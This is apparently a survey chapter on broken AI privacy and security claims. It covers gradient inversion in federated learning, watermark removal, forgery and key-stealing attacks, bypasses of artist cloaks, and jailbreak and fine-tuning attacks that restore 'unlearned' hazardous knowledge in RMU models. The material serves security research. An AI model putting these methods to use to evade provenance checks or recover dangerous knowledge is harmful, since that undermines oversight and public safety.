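Geiping and colleagues removed several of these limits nine months later. Because gradients shrink as a network learns, they matched only the gradient's direction, not its length. They also favoured smooth pictures over noisy ones. This let them recover recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained 152-layer network. Results varied, with two photographs of fish coming out clearly and one of a black swan revealing almost nothing. When they averaged the gradients of 100 small pictures, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still clearly showed what was in the original.

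The 2019 attack counts as a partial break of Google's claim, 26 months after Google made it. The break is partial because Zhu and colleagues recovered small batches of data from the gradients of untrained networks, whereas Google's server averaged updates from many users. Geiping and colleagues credit Phong and colleagues with proving in 2017 that a single linear layer leaks its input, but Google had designed its method for deep networks.

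The more modest claim of 2016, that the update alone can never reveal more than the raw data would, holds against the server because an operator with the raw data could compute the update from it.

### Secure aggregation

*Secure aggregation*, the protocol McMahan and Ramage described, prevents the server from seeing any single phone's update. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number hidden from the server. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total.

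Suppose three phones have updates of 4, 7 and 1. The first and second phones share the number 20, the first and third share 5, and the second and third share 9. The first sends 4 + 20 + 5 = 29, the second sends 7 − 20 + 9 = −4, and the third sends 1 − 5 − 9 = −13. The server can't work out a phone's update from its number alone, but when it adds all three, the shared numbers cancel and leave 12, the total of the real updates. In Google's design, the server can decrypt the average only if hundreds or thousands of phones have taken part.

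This stops the attacks of 2019 and 2020 from working on one person's update. It does not limit what the average reveals, which may be a lot when there are few participants. If two hospitals train a model together, each can subtract its own contribution from the total and obtain the other's update exactly.

Geiping and colleagues warned that secure aggregation and differential privacy can both be expensive, which gives companies a reason to use federated learning without them.

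### Dishonest servers

So far the attacker has been *honest but curious*, following the protocol and studying whatever arrives. But the server also chooses the model that the phones train. Geiping and colleagues noted that reconstruction becomes "nearly trivial" if the server's operator can tamper with that model. For example, the operator could put a fully connected layer at the front, so that simple division returns the raw input.

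Boenisch and colleagues also found a way to undo the blending. Their attack, described in the survey *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), adjusts the first layer so that each record activates a different unit. If only the record (3, 5) activates the unit in the earlier example, the other record has an error of zero there. The averages are then (0.3, 0.5) and 0.1, and dividing the first by the second gives (3, 5) again.

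Secure aggregation does not prevent this in principle, because records on other phones that leave the unit inactive add only zeros to the total, however many phones take part.

Du and colleagues consider such attacks unrealistic because they require odd layers or large changes to the weights, which the phones could detect. The cruder attacks can be detected this way, but only if someone checks. Google supplies both Gboard's model and the app that trains it, so an outsider would have to do the checking. Geiping and colleagues also found a subtler method, which they judged would be hard for users to detect. Swapping two rows of weights in the last layer makes the network confuse two labels, which produces larger errors and clearer reconstructions.

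### InstaHide

Another approach is to disguise the data before training. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed one such scheme, *InstaHide*, at the ICML conference that July. It blends each private picture with several others in random proportions, then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. A network trained on the scrambled pictures still learns to classify. The researchers argued that recovering the originals would be impractical, and they published a set of encoded pictures as a challenge.

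Flipping signs leaves the magnitude of each blended pixel visible. A value of 0.22 is encoded as either 0.22 or −0.22, and an attacker who drops the sign gets 0.22 either way. The pictures are still blended, but the scheme encodes each private picture many times, blending it with different pictures. In November 2020, Carlini, Deng and colleagues published an attack in a paper later titled *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* They trained a network to recognise which encodings shared a private picture, then solved for the picture that best explained each group. This recovered recognisable copies of the private pictures in the challenge.

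The attackers used only what the inventors had released, so this was a full break, about four months after the conference.

### The dispute over practical risk

Researchers disagree about how much gradient inversion threatens real systems. Du and colleagues reviewed the attacks, tested the leading ones on images and concluded that they are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". A separate survey, *SoK* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), ranks the attacks among the most critical threats to federated learning.

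Du and colleagues assumed a curious server, one that tries to reconstruct the phone's training images, and varied the training conditions on the phone. They scored each reconstruction by its visual distance from the original and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. With four small photographs and one local step, the best attack scored 0.019. After four local steps, both attacks they tried scored above 0.1 on both picture collections. A phone with thousands of examples would normally take far more than four steps.

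Geiping and colleagues had reported the opposite for a single picture: they recovered it just as well after 100 local steps. Their attacker knew how many steps the phone had taken and simulated them. They also used a very small step size, so the weights barely moved and the total change stayed close to a multiple of the first gradient. With a large step size, their attack failed too. Step sizes vary between real systems, so the number of local steps alone is a poor measure of safety.

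Du and colleagues found other limits that are harder to dismiss. Attacks on image networks worked mainly in the early rounds of training, and for one common network the reconstructions were useless after about 15 rounds. The attacks could handle fewer than about 30 low-resolution pictures, and even good reconstructions tended to lose details such as the time on a clock or the digits on a sign.

Simple defences also helped. Rounding each number in the update to two bits stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 5% in one of the tests. But in an earlier test by Zhu and colleagues, rounding to eight bits cut accuracy from 76.3% to 53.7%. The loss evidently depends a great deal on how the rounding is done.

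The case for taking the attacks seriously now rests mostly on language models, which Du and colleagues discussed but did not test. They expected attacks on text to be difficult, partly because most earlier attacks had targeted classifiers rather than models that predict the next word.

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, attacked three language models with up to eight billion weights. They used the gradients to narrow down which words were present, assembled candidate sentences, and chose the small set whose gradients best added up to the observed gradient. With 16 long film reviews in a batch, their reconstructions scored 76.4 out of 100 for matching word sequences on one model, against 31.6 for the best earlier attack. On a smaller model, a batch of this size took about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card at the fastest setting. The main tests used one local training step, but they report that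 taking several did not remove the leak.

Adding noise to gradients does not always protect the data either. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) recovered text from gradients with modest random noise, and their word-overlap score stayed above 70%. An earlier attack recovered almost nothing under the same noise.

Both of these attacks need one participant's gradient, which secure aggregation would hide. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the average update and is carried out by another participant rather than the server. Every participant receives the shared weights before and after each round, so the attacker computes the average update from the difference and subtracts its own contribution.

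In some language models, an attacker can tell from the non-zero rows of the gradient which words the other participants used, a leak that McMahan and colleagues had described in 2016. The attacker proposes sentences made of those words and tests whether each one's gradient fits the average gradient. It then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find. In a test with four participants and 128 sentences, the first pass found 51 sentences and seven more passes found another 49, with no false ones. In smaller tests on 32 sentences from emails, each with at most 48 words or word pieces, the attacker recovered every sentence exactly.

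| Study | Attacker | Data behind the update | Local steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Curious server | Up to 8 small images, untrained network | 1 | Near-exact copies |
| Geiping and colleagues | Curious server | 1 to 100 images | 1, or up to 100 for a single image | Single images recognisable, and a few in a batch of 100 |
| Du and colleagues | Curious server | 4 or 8 small images | 1 to 8 | Unrecognisable from 4 steps |
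| Li and Li | Curious server | Up to 128 texts | 1 in the main tests | Much of the text at 16, some at 128 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Curious server | Batches of text, with added noise | 1 | Word overlap above 70% |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Curious participant | Averages over 256 to 65,536 words or word pieces | 1 in the main tests | Every sentence exact in some small averages, almost none in the largest |

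The participant attack also weakens the 2016 claim that federated learning is strictly preferable to collecting the data. If a company trained the model in its own data centre, other users would not see the weights after each round, so they could not carry out this attack.

The attack works fully on only one family of language models, and it produced some false sentences when the texts were long. Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried stopped it, although the results of Kalikman and colleagues suggest that a better attack might tolerate some. Above all, recovery falls towards zero as the average covers more text, but with 64 participants contributing eight short sentences each, the attacker still recovered 43.2% of the sentences from a small model. A keyboard company that averages over thousands of phones is much better protected than a handful of hospitals or law firms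 fine-tuning a language model together, yet the hospitals and law firms are the most likely to choose federated learning because their records are confidential.

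## Watermarks for machine-generated text and images

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's output so that a detector can identify where it came from. A teacher might use one to spot an essay written by a chatbot, and a newspaper might use one to check whether a photograph is real.

Developers can promise four things about a watermark. *Detectability* means the detector finds the mark in unaltered output and rarely finds it anywhere else. *Unchanged quality* means marked output is as good as unmarked output. *Resistance to removal* means nobody can erase the mark without spoiling the text or picture, and *resistance to forgery* means nobody can put the mark on something the model didn't produce. Many disputes over whether a watermark is "broken" arise because attackers removed or forged a mark whose inventors had promised mainly detectability and quality. Forgery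 may be more harmful than removal, since a forger could put a company's mark on abusive text and blame its model.

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a simple text watermark that later researchers have attacked more than any other. Before the model chooses each token, the watermark seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

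With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If a green token and a red token are equally likely at first, the green token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the red token starts with a probability of 0.99, as "Obama" might after "Barack", the green token's probability rises only from 0.01 to 0.07. The text therefore still reads normally, but passages that leave little choice of words, such as computer code or famous quotations, are only weakly watermarked.

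The detector doesn't need the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens and works out how surprising that count would be if the writer had known nothing about the lists. If the text has T tokens, of which G are green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the test is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is how many more green tokens the passage has than chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of random variation. For T = 200 and γ = 0.5, chance would produce about 100 green tokens, with typical variation of about 7.1. A passage with 140 green tokens has z = 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with z above 4, which happens with unmarked text about three times in 100,000. If an edit leaves only 115 green tokens, z falls to 2.1 and the detector misses the passage.

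An editor who doesn't know the lists can still lower the count of green tokens. Each replacement token has an even chance of being green, and it also redraws the list for the next token. In a passage that is 70% green, one replacement therefore removes about 0.4 green tokens on average. About 30 scattered replacements bring the count from 140 down to the threshold, and about 63 bring it to 115.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected the watermark in 98.4% of about 500 unedited 200-token passages. They claimed that it "cannot be removed without modifying a significant fraction of the generated tokens", and estimated that fraction at a quarter or more for long texts. Their threat model excluded paraphrasing by hand and assumed that the attacker's other models were much weaker than the watermarked one. They did not claim that the watermark resists forgery, and when the lists of green words are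 public, anyone can forge it by choosing those words on purpose.

### SynthID-Text

The green list makes some words more likely than they would be under the model's original probabilities. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2024, avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. In the simplest version, the model draws two candidate words instead of one. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The model outputs the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

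Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. Both draws are "overcast" 36% of the time, and they differ 48% of the time. When they differ, each word is equally likely to win, averaged over all possible keys, so "overcast" keeps its original probability of 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6. But the winner's average score is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for ordinary text, because the better of two different words scores 1 three times in four. The full system runs many such rounds for each word, and the detector adds up the evidence over the whole passage.

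The *Nature* paper's main claim was that this method marks text without lowering its quality. In a trial of nearly 20 million responses, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and compared the ratings of those answers with the ratings of unmarked ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared answers side by side saw none either. Dathathri and colleagues also warned that paraphrasing weakens the mark and that attackers might steal or forge it.

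### Removal by paraphrasing

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether their own watermark could be removed by having a smaller language model replace words at random positions in 500 passages. Replacing up to 10% of the words barely affected detection. At 30% the attack worked much better, but the text became about three times as hard for a language model to predict, a sign that its quality had suffered.

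A dedicated paraphrasing model did better within two months. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used a paraphraser with 11 billion weights to rewrite passages, and detection of one model's watermarked text fell from 100% to under 60%. This was an out-of-scope break, because the paraphraser was larger than the model whose text it rewrote and changed far more than a few words.

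Much of the original green-list team responded in June 2023 with *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. Paraphrasers tend to leave some phrases intact, so evidence of the watermark accumulates over a long text. After people rewrote the passages, the detector could still find the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. A school essay could be that long, but a product review or a social media post would not be.

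The watermark that OpenAI released in October 2026 does worse on short text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives the company's figures for 200-token passages. The detector catches about 80% of unedited passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, and 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 short passages that a teacher checks, a chatbot wrote 1,000 and people wrote the rest. If nobody edits anything, the detector catches 800 chatbot passages and wrongly flags 90 human ones. If everyone who used the chatbot changes a quarter of the words, it catches 170 and still wrongly flags 90, so about a third of the passages it flags were written by people.

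### Stealing the pattern

A secret key is supposed to stop outsiders from learning which words are green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues knew that an attacker could collect a model's output and tabulate which words follow which. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each green list depends on one previous token, a complete table requires about 2.5 billion tokens. With three previous tokens it requires about 6 × 10¹⁸, and they judged this kind of attack ineffective.

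An attacker doesn't need the complete table. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated method that estimates the favoured, or green, words from a model's ordinary answers, because words that turn up unusually often in a given context are probably green. The attacker can use these estimates to steer a second language model towards green words, to forge the mark, or to steer a paraphraser away from them, to remove it. Both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and the queries cost less than $50. One target was a later version of the green list that depends on several previous tokens.

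This counts as a partial break of the secret-key version, 13 months after it was published. With only an ordinary customer's access, the attackers learned much of what the key was supposed to hide. The claim that removing the watermark requires changing many tokens still holds, and the forgery did not contradict any claim made for the watermark.

*DITTO* (2025) forges watermarks by distillation: a student model trained on watermarked answers reproduces the pattern in new text. It also reports a 2024 claim that integer programming, a standard optimisation method, can recover green lists without access to the detector. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) notes that stealing attacks have mostly targeted variants of the green list, so there is much less evidence about how well SynthID-Text would withstand them.

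### Image watermarks

A picture has more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does. Some schemes add the mark to a finished picture, usually with one neural network to embed it and another to read it. Others build it into the process that generates the picture.

A public competition at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, *Erasing the Invisible*, tested how well invisible watermarks resist removal. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), the competition had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked pictures. In one track the contestants knew the watermarking method but not its settings, and in the other they knew neither. The organisers measured how many pictures a detector still flagged when set to raise one false alarm per thousand unmarked pictures, and scored the damage to each picture by combining eight quality measures. The winners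 removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little visible damage.

Entrants other than the winners also succeeded. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes the entry that came fifth out of 65, which erased a watermark called StegaStamp from all 150 test pictures. StegaStamp's inventors designed it to hide web links in printed photographs and promised that the links would survive printing and rephotographing. That promise did not cover deliberate removal, so the break is out of scope.

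The fifth-placed team wrote a new watermark over the old one. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) suggests that this works so well because embedding a mark and removing one are almost the same optimisation problem, since both require a change that a detector can pick up but people can't see. In tests of eight attacking marks against six targets, marks added to finished pictures disappeared when the same method was applied again. The ZoDiac method overwrote the marks built in during generation. Because the attacker leaves a new, valid mark behind, overwriting forges a watermark as well as removing one.

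Google's SynthID for images is the most widely used of these schemes. Google launched it in August 2023 and said the mark would survive filters, colour changes and compression, but might not survive extreme manipulation. *MarkNull* (2026) tested removal attacks on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3, using the Gemini chatbot to check for the mark. It reports that SynthID withstood one older attack but suffered a "catastrophic failure" against more advanced ones. This would be a partial break after three years, although the test needs repeating on a larger set of pictures.

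An attacker with access to a watermark detector can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) presents such an attack and a defence. The defence combines a long-term secret with a fresh one for each picture, so that what an attacker learns from one query doesn't help with the next.

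### The impossibility argument

So far each attack has targeted particular schemes. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argued that a better scheme would not solve the problem. They call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the output, and they proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

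- The attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still a good answer to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long series of them can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

The attack changes a small part of the text, keeps the change only if the quality holds, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice among all good answers to the prompt and almost independent of the original. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a tiny share of those answers, so it almost certainly misses the new text. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme. Zhang and colleagues used the attack to remove three text watermarks, including the green list, as well as image watermarks, with only minor loss of quality.

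Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so an attacker could remove the watermark with models that could not have produced the original. This answers the objection that anyone able to judge and rewrite text this well does not need the watermarked model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had made a similar point about paraphrasing. Zhang and colleagues also expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

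Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. Every altered text they examined still bore traces of its original after hundreds of edits, so the edits were not producing a random good answer. The best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or 10% counting only those in which people judged that the quality had held up. These results are good evidence that the attack was hard to carry out with the tools of 2025. They don't refute the theorem, and a better judge or larger edits would make the attack more effective.

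The theorem also doesn't rule out weaker guarantees, such as a watermark that survives cropping or one that survives edits to a fixed share of the words. Either would catch people who make no effort to hide their use of AI. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark, and adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That answer may satisfy someone asking who wrote the words, but not a teacher who wants to know whether a student worked out the ideas.

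### Cloaks for artists

Artists use hidden signals for the opposite purpose, to stop image generators from learning from their work. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced Glaze in February 2023. It makes small changes to a picture so that a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. If Φ is the network that summarises a picture for the generator, x the artwork and x_T a copy redrawn in another style, Glaze looks for a change δ that solves

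minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖², with δ too small to notice

Glaze uses the same kind of search that produces adversarial examples. Shan and colleagues reported that it disrupted style copying more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% of the time against countermeasures. Their second tool, Nightshade (October 2023), is meant to damage the image generator. Fewer than 100 altered pictures could make a leading generator draw the wrong thing when someone asked for a particular subject, such as a dog.

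In October 2023, after eight months, a cleaning method called IMPRESS partially broke Glaze. In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues published *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They processed protected pictures with simple, widely available tools, such as software that enlarges images, before training a generator on them. People who compared the results found the copied styles convincing, and the researchers concluded that every protection they tested was easy to bypass. Glaze was therefore fully broken after 16 months.

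The Glaze team released an updated version, and had said from the start that Glaze was not a permanent solution. Hönig and colleagues consider updates inadequate because artists can't take back pictures that others have already downloaded. Anyone who kept those files can wait for a better attack and use it on them.

In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a tool that recognised pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of the alteration. Nightshade's inventors had said they wanted to make unlicensed training more expensive, so that companies would prefer to pay artists. Cleaning pictures with an automatic tool adds only a small cost.

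### Watermarking under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

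The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply, and the European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. It requires two layers of marking for pictures, audio and video: digitally signed information attached to the file, and an invisible watermark in the content. Plain text can't carry attached information, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. Companies must watermark text of more than 200 tokens, even though the watermark may be less reliable.

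Several large companies now watermark text:

| Company | Text watermark | Where it applies | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini, since 2024 | Not covered here |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Claude, worldwide | Approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; optional for API customers | Researchers first |

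Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) dates Google's use of the method to 2024. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes OpenAI's launch. For images, audio and video, *Dream machine* (2026) reports that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion items by May 2026, and that OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Kakao had also adopted it.

The companies promise little about how well watermarks resist removal. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can hide the mark. On six older Claude models, the mark may also fail when a customer changes the settings that control how much the model's word choices vary.

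Within days of Anthropic's announcement, developers released tools to remove the watermark. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 14,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred one of them. The stars are evidence of demand, but little evidence that the tool works. Claude's watermark is in the choice of words, so a tool that only removes invisible characters would leave it in place.

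The code requires more than the companies promise. Bontcheva and colleagues list paraphrasing and repeated translation among the ordinary changes that marking should withstand, and they require companies to test against deliberate removal and forgery. But companies choose which attacks are plausible enough to test, and the code sets no minimum detection rate. A watermark that goes undetected in 83% of passages after a quarter of the words change could therefore comply, if regulators accept that nothing better is technically feasible. The code also lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts until more reliable ones exist.

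## Machine unlearning and tamper-resistant model weights

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects part of its training data. Researchers use the term for work with two aims, privacy and safety. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and a model trained on that data may have memorised it. For safety, developers want to remove knowledge from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

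Unlearning done to meet a privacy request targets particular records, and it succeeds if the model is as it would have been without them. Dangerous knowledge is harder to specify because it is spread across a huge number of documents that nobody can fully list. Removing it from a model's ordinary answers also achieves little if an attacker can still extract it another way.

### Exact unlearning by retraining

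Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, strictly defined the privacy aim. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many models, each with some probability. A method unlearns a record if those probabilities are then exactly the same as if the record had never been in the training data.

Retraining from scratch without the record meets this definition, but it is slow. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which retrains only part of the system:

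1. The company splits its data into shards and puts each record in exactly one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding the data slice by slice and saving a copy of the weights before each new slice.
3. The models answer together, for example by majority vote.
4. When someone asks for a deletion, the company takes the copy it saved just before that record's slice and retrains that one model from there, without the record.

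If a million records are split evenly into 20 shards, deleting one record affects only the model trained on its shard of 50,000. If the record was in the shard's last slice, only the final stage of that model's training needs repeating.

The company throws away every computation that used the record, so an attacker who studies the new models can't recover anything that only that record contained. This guarantee assumes the company is honest. The new models may still contain a fact from the deleted record if another customer's record includes it.

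SISA saves a limited amount of work. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled eight unlearning requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures with the right label among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from networks already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

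Retraining language models takes much more computation. The seven-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 took more than 184,000 hours of graphics processor time to train. Splitting its data into 20 shards would still leave up to 9,200 hours of retraining for a single deletion, and each of the 20 models would have learned from only a twentieth of the text.

### Erasing Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (October 2023), Eldan and Russinovich proposed a method that takes much less computation. They used *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. They wrote that in about one processor-hour of fine-tuning Llama 2, they could "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content." This is *approximate unlearning*, which is meant to imitate the result of retraining but has no proof that it succeeds.

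Eldan and Russinovich taught the model what to write in place of the original text. They replaced about 1,500 expressions in the books with generic ones ("Quidditch" became "Skyball"), recorded how the model continued the altered text, and trained it to continue the real text in the same way. They explain that the more obvious approach, reversing the loss so that the model learns to predict the books badly, does damage. Penalising the last word of "Hello. My name is Harry", for example, mostly teaches the model to misunderstand "my name is".

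They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books, to see which words it came to favour. If v is the score a model gives a possible next word, they computed

v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_further − v_original)

with α = 5. Suppose that after "His best friends were" the original model gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "Tom" a score of 6, and the further-trained copy gives them 12 and 5. The generic score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, while "Tom" keeps its 6 and becomes the word to learn.

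The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and its results on general tests barely changed. Eldan and Russinovich reported a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools. They also warned that their tests might miss cleverer ways of extracting the knowledge, and they published the model so that others could try to extract it.

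Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) did so the same month, in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They searched about 1,000 passages from the first four books for ones that the altered model still seemed to recognise as well as the original did, and found 188. Given the first 200 words of each, the altered model continued with text that closely matched the real story 5.3% of the time. Its answers also correctly named Hagrid's giant spider as Aragog and said that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts, although they placed the bank in "the Harry Roper series by T.L. Knighton".

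This counts as a partial break because Eldan and Russinovich had invited attacks of any kind, and it came less than a month after their claim. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, repeated it with very little effort, running the model on a 2019 iMac and getting two explicit mentions of Harry Potter from ten prompts. One of the mentions credited the books to Terry Pratchett.

The familiarity score overstated how much the model had forgotten, because it gives higher marks to text that contains names from the books, and the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid those names. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used trivia questions instead, and the altered model did about as well as the original. It did slightly better on questions that needed a short written answer. The fine-tuning did have some real effect, since familiarity also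 stayed lower when the prompts were in Spanish or Russian.

Lynch and colleagues also fine-tuned the altered model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, which brought its familiarity with them close to the original level. This result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights or simply taught the model the books again.

### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

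Researchers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model need a way to measure it, but publishing dangerous questions and answers could help an attacker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material but not sensitive itself. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

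In the same paper, published in March 2024, Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method that became known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It works on *activations*, the internal values a model computes as it reads a text. Fine-tuning minimises a loss with two parts:

L = ‖M(x_f) − t‖² + α‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

M gives the activations at one layer of the model being changed, and M₀ gives those of the original model. The text x_f is hazardous and x_r is harmless. The first part pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a target t that is useless for answering. In the earliest version, t was the original activation shifted from the model's activation for "expert" towards its activation for "novice"; RMU uses a random direction. The second part keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. The later layers then receive noise whenever a hazardous subject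 comes up, and the model writes gibberish.

The earliest version cut the biology score of Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security declined sharply.

Li and colleagues argued that unlearning protects better than refusal training, which attackers can get past with a *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. "Even if they are jailbroken", they wrote, unlearned models lack the dangerous knowledge. As evidence, they reported that simple classifiers trained to read the answers off the unlearned model's activations did little better than guessing. They also found that an automated jailbreak that worked on the original model in under 50 steps got only gibberish from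 the unlearned one after 2,500 steps and seven hours, though they tried this on just two questions.

The threat model covered people who use a company's model over the internet. It excluded fine-tuning after unlearning, because the company can always run the unlearning last.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an August 2024 study, led by the same Nathaniel Li, in which people used handwritten jailbreaks to recover harmful information from an RMU model that had withstood many automated attacks. This partially broke the claim, under the conditions it covered, five months after it was made.

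*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) also tested RMU and an older method with ordinary prompts, and reports that simple rewording raised scores by up to 1,750%. A score can rise that much, or 18.5-fold, only if it starts below 5.5%, so some of the gain probably came from getting a damaged model to answer in a usable form.

### Hidden or removed

Jailbreaks show that some knowledge remains after unlearning, but not how much. In autumn 2024, two teams measured how much remained by working directly on the weights.

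In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the published RMU version of Zephyr. For comparison, they separately trained Zephyr with NPO, another unlearning method, and with DPO, used here as ordinary refusal training. The table gives the three models' scores on the biology questions. Untreated Zephyr scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
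|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Blocking one direction in the activations of each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised opening to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting up to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The ten examples contained none of the hazardous knowledge, so it must still have been in the model. RMU was easier to break than refusal training. NPO was the hardest to break but did more damage to general knowledge.

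The optimised opening was a modified version of the automated jailbreak that Li and colleagues had found useless. Łucki and colleagues point out that the standard attack works poorly against the noise RMU adds, so its failure was misleading, much as gradient masking had misled the inventors of image defences. They also found that their own attack was limited, because the openings that scored best on multiple-choice questions didn't always restore normal conversation.

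Deeb and Roger wanted a general test of whether knowledge has been removed from a model or only hidden. Suppose someone makes a model unlearn that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the fact is really gone, the weights should differ only by chance from those of a model that had learned and then unlearned 1949 instead. In information theory terms, the *mutual information* between the weights and the answer is zero.

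Nobody can compute that for a large model, so they approximated it. They gathered facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts (628 of them) and tested it on the remaining 157. Retraining can't teach the test facts, so any that come back were hidden. They compared the result with that of the original model after the same retraining:

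recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

On the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, whenever the model had learned the facts in its original training. This measure slightly exaggerates how much knowledge remained, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 60%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

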